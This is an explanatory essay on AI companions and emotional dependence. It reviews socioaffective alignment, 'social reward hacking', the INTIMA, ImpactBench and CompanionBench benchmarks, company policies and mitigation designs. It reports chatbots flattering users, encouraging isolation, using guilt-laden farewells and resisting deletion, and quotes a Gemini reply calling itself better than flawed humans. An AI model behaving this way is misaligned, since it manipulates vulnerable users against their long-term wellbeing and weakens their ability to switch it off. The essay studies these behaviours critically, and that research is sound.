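Developers usually try to align a chatbot with its users by assuming that each user has fixed goals the chatbot can learn from instructions and ratings. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a long relationship with a chatbot can change both the goals and the ratings. Suppose a man starts using an AI companion because he wants the confidence to date. Six months later he would rather spend his evenings with the companion, and he rates it highly. The companion now gives him what he wants, but his ratings can't show that it failed to help him with his original goal.

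Kirk and colleagues define socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. They call one kind of failure "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. One of their examples is flattery that arises from training on approval. Another is a companion that users can't bear to delete, which is a failure because people should be able to switch off an AI system without resistance.

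Social reward hacking overlaps with the supernormal-stimulus claim, but it doesn't require the chatbot's cues to be stronger than a person's. An adequate imitation of a friend could also gain ratings while harming the user.

The paper sets out three dilemmas for developers: how far a companion should satisfy users' present wishes when these conflict with their later wellbeing, how much it may influence their choices, and how to balance its company against that of people. It offers no formula or training method, so developers would have to work out how to apply the idea.

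### Rewarding what people think a month later

Developers could train chatbots on ratings that users give later. Because the friendly chatbot's advantage shrank over the month of the British trial, Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval. Later ratings would reduce the incentive to make a chatbot warmer, but a developer who used them would still choose the friendly version because its advantage didn't disappear.

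What developers measure matters as much as how long they wait to measure it. Sadness about losing the chatbot grew during the month, so a developer who asked people how much they would miss it could end up rewarding attachment. Chai's researchers waited thirty days before judging their chatbots, but they measured whether people were still using the app, which could reflect dependence as well as satisfaction.

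Wellbeing is a better target, but small differences in it are hard to detect. The friendly and cold versions differed by at most 0.04 standard deviations on the trial's two health scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a developer would need about 10,000 users in each group. A large company could manage this, but most companion apps would struggle. If the true difference is zero, rewarding wellbeing would remove the advantage that warmth gets from users' first impressions, but it would not make the chatbot colder.

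Developers also can't tell from a monthly score which replies helped. Someone who has 20 conversations of 15 replies each that month has read 300 replies before filling in the questionnaire. Developers could more easily use the scores to choose between versions of a chatbot than to train it reply by reply.

### Limiting warmth

A developer can also limit relationship-seeking directly. One method is to steer the model, as in the British trial. Another, sketched here as an illustration, is to subtract a penalty during training:

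adjusted reward = approval − k × max(0, s − c)

Here s is a reply's relationship-seeking score, c is the highest score that avoids a penalty, and k sets the size of the penalty. Suppose c is 5 and k is 2. A gushing reply with an approval rating of 8 and a relationship-seeking score of 7 gets 8 − 4 = 4. A plainer reply with an approval rating of 7 and a relationship-seeking score of 5 still gets 7, so training favours it even though raters liked it slightly less. Replies below the limit get no bonus for being colder.

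Limiting the AI's warmth has the best evidence of these changes, because Kirk and colleagues tested different levels of friendliness on people. Friendlier versions were no more helpful, so most users would probably lose little practical value if warmth were lowered. But this limit would not reduce the reliance that comes from discussing emotional topics.

### How INTIMA measures companionship

A company has to measure companionship behaviour before it can limit it. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) introduces a benchmark, or standard test, for doing so. The researchers collected 698 posts containing the word "companion" from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and picked out 53 detailed personal accounts. From these they listed behaviours such as naming the chatbot, confiding grief and preferring it to people. Three language models then each wrote four test messages for each of 31 behaviours,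 and the researchers dropped four poor ones, leaving 368. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them.

Each model under test answered every message once. Another language model, Qwen-3, then rated how strongly each reply showed the following behaviours:

| Encourages companionship | Maintains boundaries |
|---|---|
| Flatters or agrees too readily | Refuses to act as a person |
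| Expresses humanlike feelings or experiences | Points out that it is a program |
| Keeps the conversation going | Says it can't replace a professional |
| Presents itself as better than people | Directs the user to other people |

All four models encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The imbalance was largest in Gemma-3 and smallest in Phi-4. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. But when users described loneliness or distress, it set few boundaries, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable, although o3-mini's results don't fit that pattern well.

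A later study, *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), used three AI judges instead of one to make the same ratings. The three judges all gave different ratings in about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if each had chosen at random between low, medium and high. The ratings therefore seem fairly consistent, though AI judges may share the same biases.

It is less clear what a good score would be. The benchmark treats follow-up questions as a way of keeping users talking, but an attentive friend asks them too. Kaffee and colleagues didn't collect replies from human friends, so their results can't show whether chatbots exaggerate friendly behaviour or just imitate it. Collecting friends' replies to the same 368 messages would allow that comparison.

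### Longer conversations with newer models

INTIMA tests single replies, but a chatbot may give way when a user keeps pressing. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten recent general-purpose models in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Twelve of their measures looked for behaviour that could create emotional dependence, such as claiming to have feelings for the user or encouraging secrecy from parents. On average, the models avoided this behaviour in only 35% of conversations. They did badly on several related measures:

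| Behaviour | Conversations in which models avoided it |
|---|---|
| Inviting the user to continue or come back | 1.7% |
| Using pet names or endearments | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Flattering or praising excessively | 36.7% |

Each percentage comes from 60 conversations, so 1.7% is one conversation. The simulated users were trying to draw out the behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. An AI judge decided what counted. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases they reviewed, but it may have treated some polite offers of further help as attempts to keep the user.

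Encouraging isolation was the rarest companionship behaviour in INTIMA but was common here, possibly because of the repeated pressure. In one conversation, a user complained about a sister's unsolicited advice and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better. Its first answer, the only one a single-reply test would have recorded, distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

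*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 28 models support people, not whether they create dependence. Each model talked to 500 simulated users for 20 turns. The users revealed more when they felt understood, and withdrew when the model lectured them or rushed to a solution. The most common failure was offering warm words instead of real support. Three models specialised for role play ranked near the bottom.

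GPT-4o ranked 27th of the 28 models in English, even though many of its users grieved when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The top model was GPT-5.5. If the simulated users are realistic, a chatbot can create strong bonds without giving especially good support, as one would expect when a cue no longer reliably comes with its benefit. However, Liu and colleagues' tests had no human comparison and no users who had known a model for months.

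### What companies do about emotional reliance

OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety risk. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define which attachments are unhealthy. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. That range covers conversations with people in distress generally, not just those about emotional reliance.

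ImpactBench's results for more recent models are less favourable. The best score for avoiding dependence was about 60%, so OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models must each have shown the unwanted behaviour in at least about 40% of conversations. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI measured improvement over its own earlier model, while ImpactBench used simulated users who applied pressure.

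The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is more general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises it around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that made someone reluctant to see friends would seem to violate this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models did not yet fully meet it.

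OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers. In December 2025, it published principles for users aged 13 to 17, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that ChatGPT is more cautious about romantic or sexualised role play with them. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a teen version that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that by doing this the company has admitted it could remove harmful features for adults too. OpenAI could reply that adults are entitled to choose an affectionate chatbot, but this doesn't explain why affection should be the default.

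Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group based this verdict on failures in five areas, not on emotional reliance alone.

Outside tests of Anthropic's models have had mixed results. On the INTIMA benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 set few boundaries with vulnerable users. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best dependence score in ImpactBench, avoiding the unwanted behaviour in 43 of 72 conversations. The two tests differ too much to show whether Anthropic's models improved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.

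Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, according to Liu and colleagues. The ban removes every cue for teenagers who obey it but changes nothing for adults. Replika's chief executive has defended the cues themselves, asking in a 2023 remark quoted by Kirk and colleagues how anyone could fail to fall in love with something "always there for you, that never criticises you". INTIMA, ImpactBench and CompanionBench did not test Character.AI or Replika, so De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells is a better guide to both apps.

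### Keeping the support and removing the guilt

De Freitas thinks developers should allow attachment, because it can be good for people, but avoid engineering dependence. He would keep consistent availability, validation and empathy. He would remove feigned distress, appeals to guilt and descriptions of physical restraint when someone tries to leave. He would also end abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to crises, which make the companion less dependable.

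His own experiments support removing needy farewells, which gained less than half a minute of use and made people much more inclined to quit the app. But the most effective farewell hinted at something the user would miss. It involves no distress, so developers would need a separate rule against it.

Chatbots probably exaggerate availability and validation more than any other cues, so De Freitas's proposal would weaken their effect on the caregiving system but leave their effect on the attachment system almost unchanged. Anyone who thinks constant availability is itself harmful would want further changes, such as time limits.

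Researchers who classify real conversations similarly distinguish affection from harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), calling a chatbot a friend doesn't count as dependency if the person still functions well, and neither does talking to it for a long time. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reserves "overreliance" for reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. A company that adopted these definitions could intervene when someone stopped seeing friends, without penalising every user who says "love you" to a chatbot.

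Companies could enforce such rules with a second model that checks replies before users see them. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes one for companion apps, CompanionGuard, which learns from the turns at which companions failed in safety tests. A check like this could block a guilt-inducing farewell without changing the rest of the character.

Developers could also design AI companions to leave on a happy note when a user is ready. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular with children in the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset their owners, but some that had been well cared for found a partner and moved away. Such an ending for AI companions is only a suggestion, and a user who wasn't ready might grieve just as much.

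### What restraint could cost

A more restrained chatbot might be less useful to isolated people, even though friendliness brought no average health benefit in the British trial. CompanionBench also suggests that some kinds of restraint make people confide less. After adjustment for the models' overall ability, users confided less in models that were better at challenging them and more in models that were better at staying with an uncertain feeling. A developer might therefore do better to remove claims of love and keep the patient listening than to make every reply less warm.

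Changing an existing companion can also cause grief, so developers could apply new limits only to new users, or introduce them slowly. For example, a company could lower the steering dose from 0.5 to 0.2 over twelve weeks, by 0.025 a week, while keeping the character's name and memories. It should tell users about the change, since secretly altering someone's companion would also be manipulative. Nobody appears to have tested whether a gradual change prevents grief, but researchers could do so by randomly assigning willing users to a slow or a sudden change.

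Some users would leave for a product with fewer safeguards. Suppose that 20% of an app's users become dependent, and that a version with more safeguards would reduce this to 12%. If users who leave move to a rival where 40% become dependent, the benefit disappears once about 29% of the app's users have left. The most attached users may be the most likely to leave, in which case fewer departures would cancel the benefit. The risk is probably highest for limiting warmth, because many users value it, and lowest for removing guilt-inducing farewells, because few people would look for them elsewhere.
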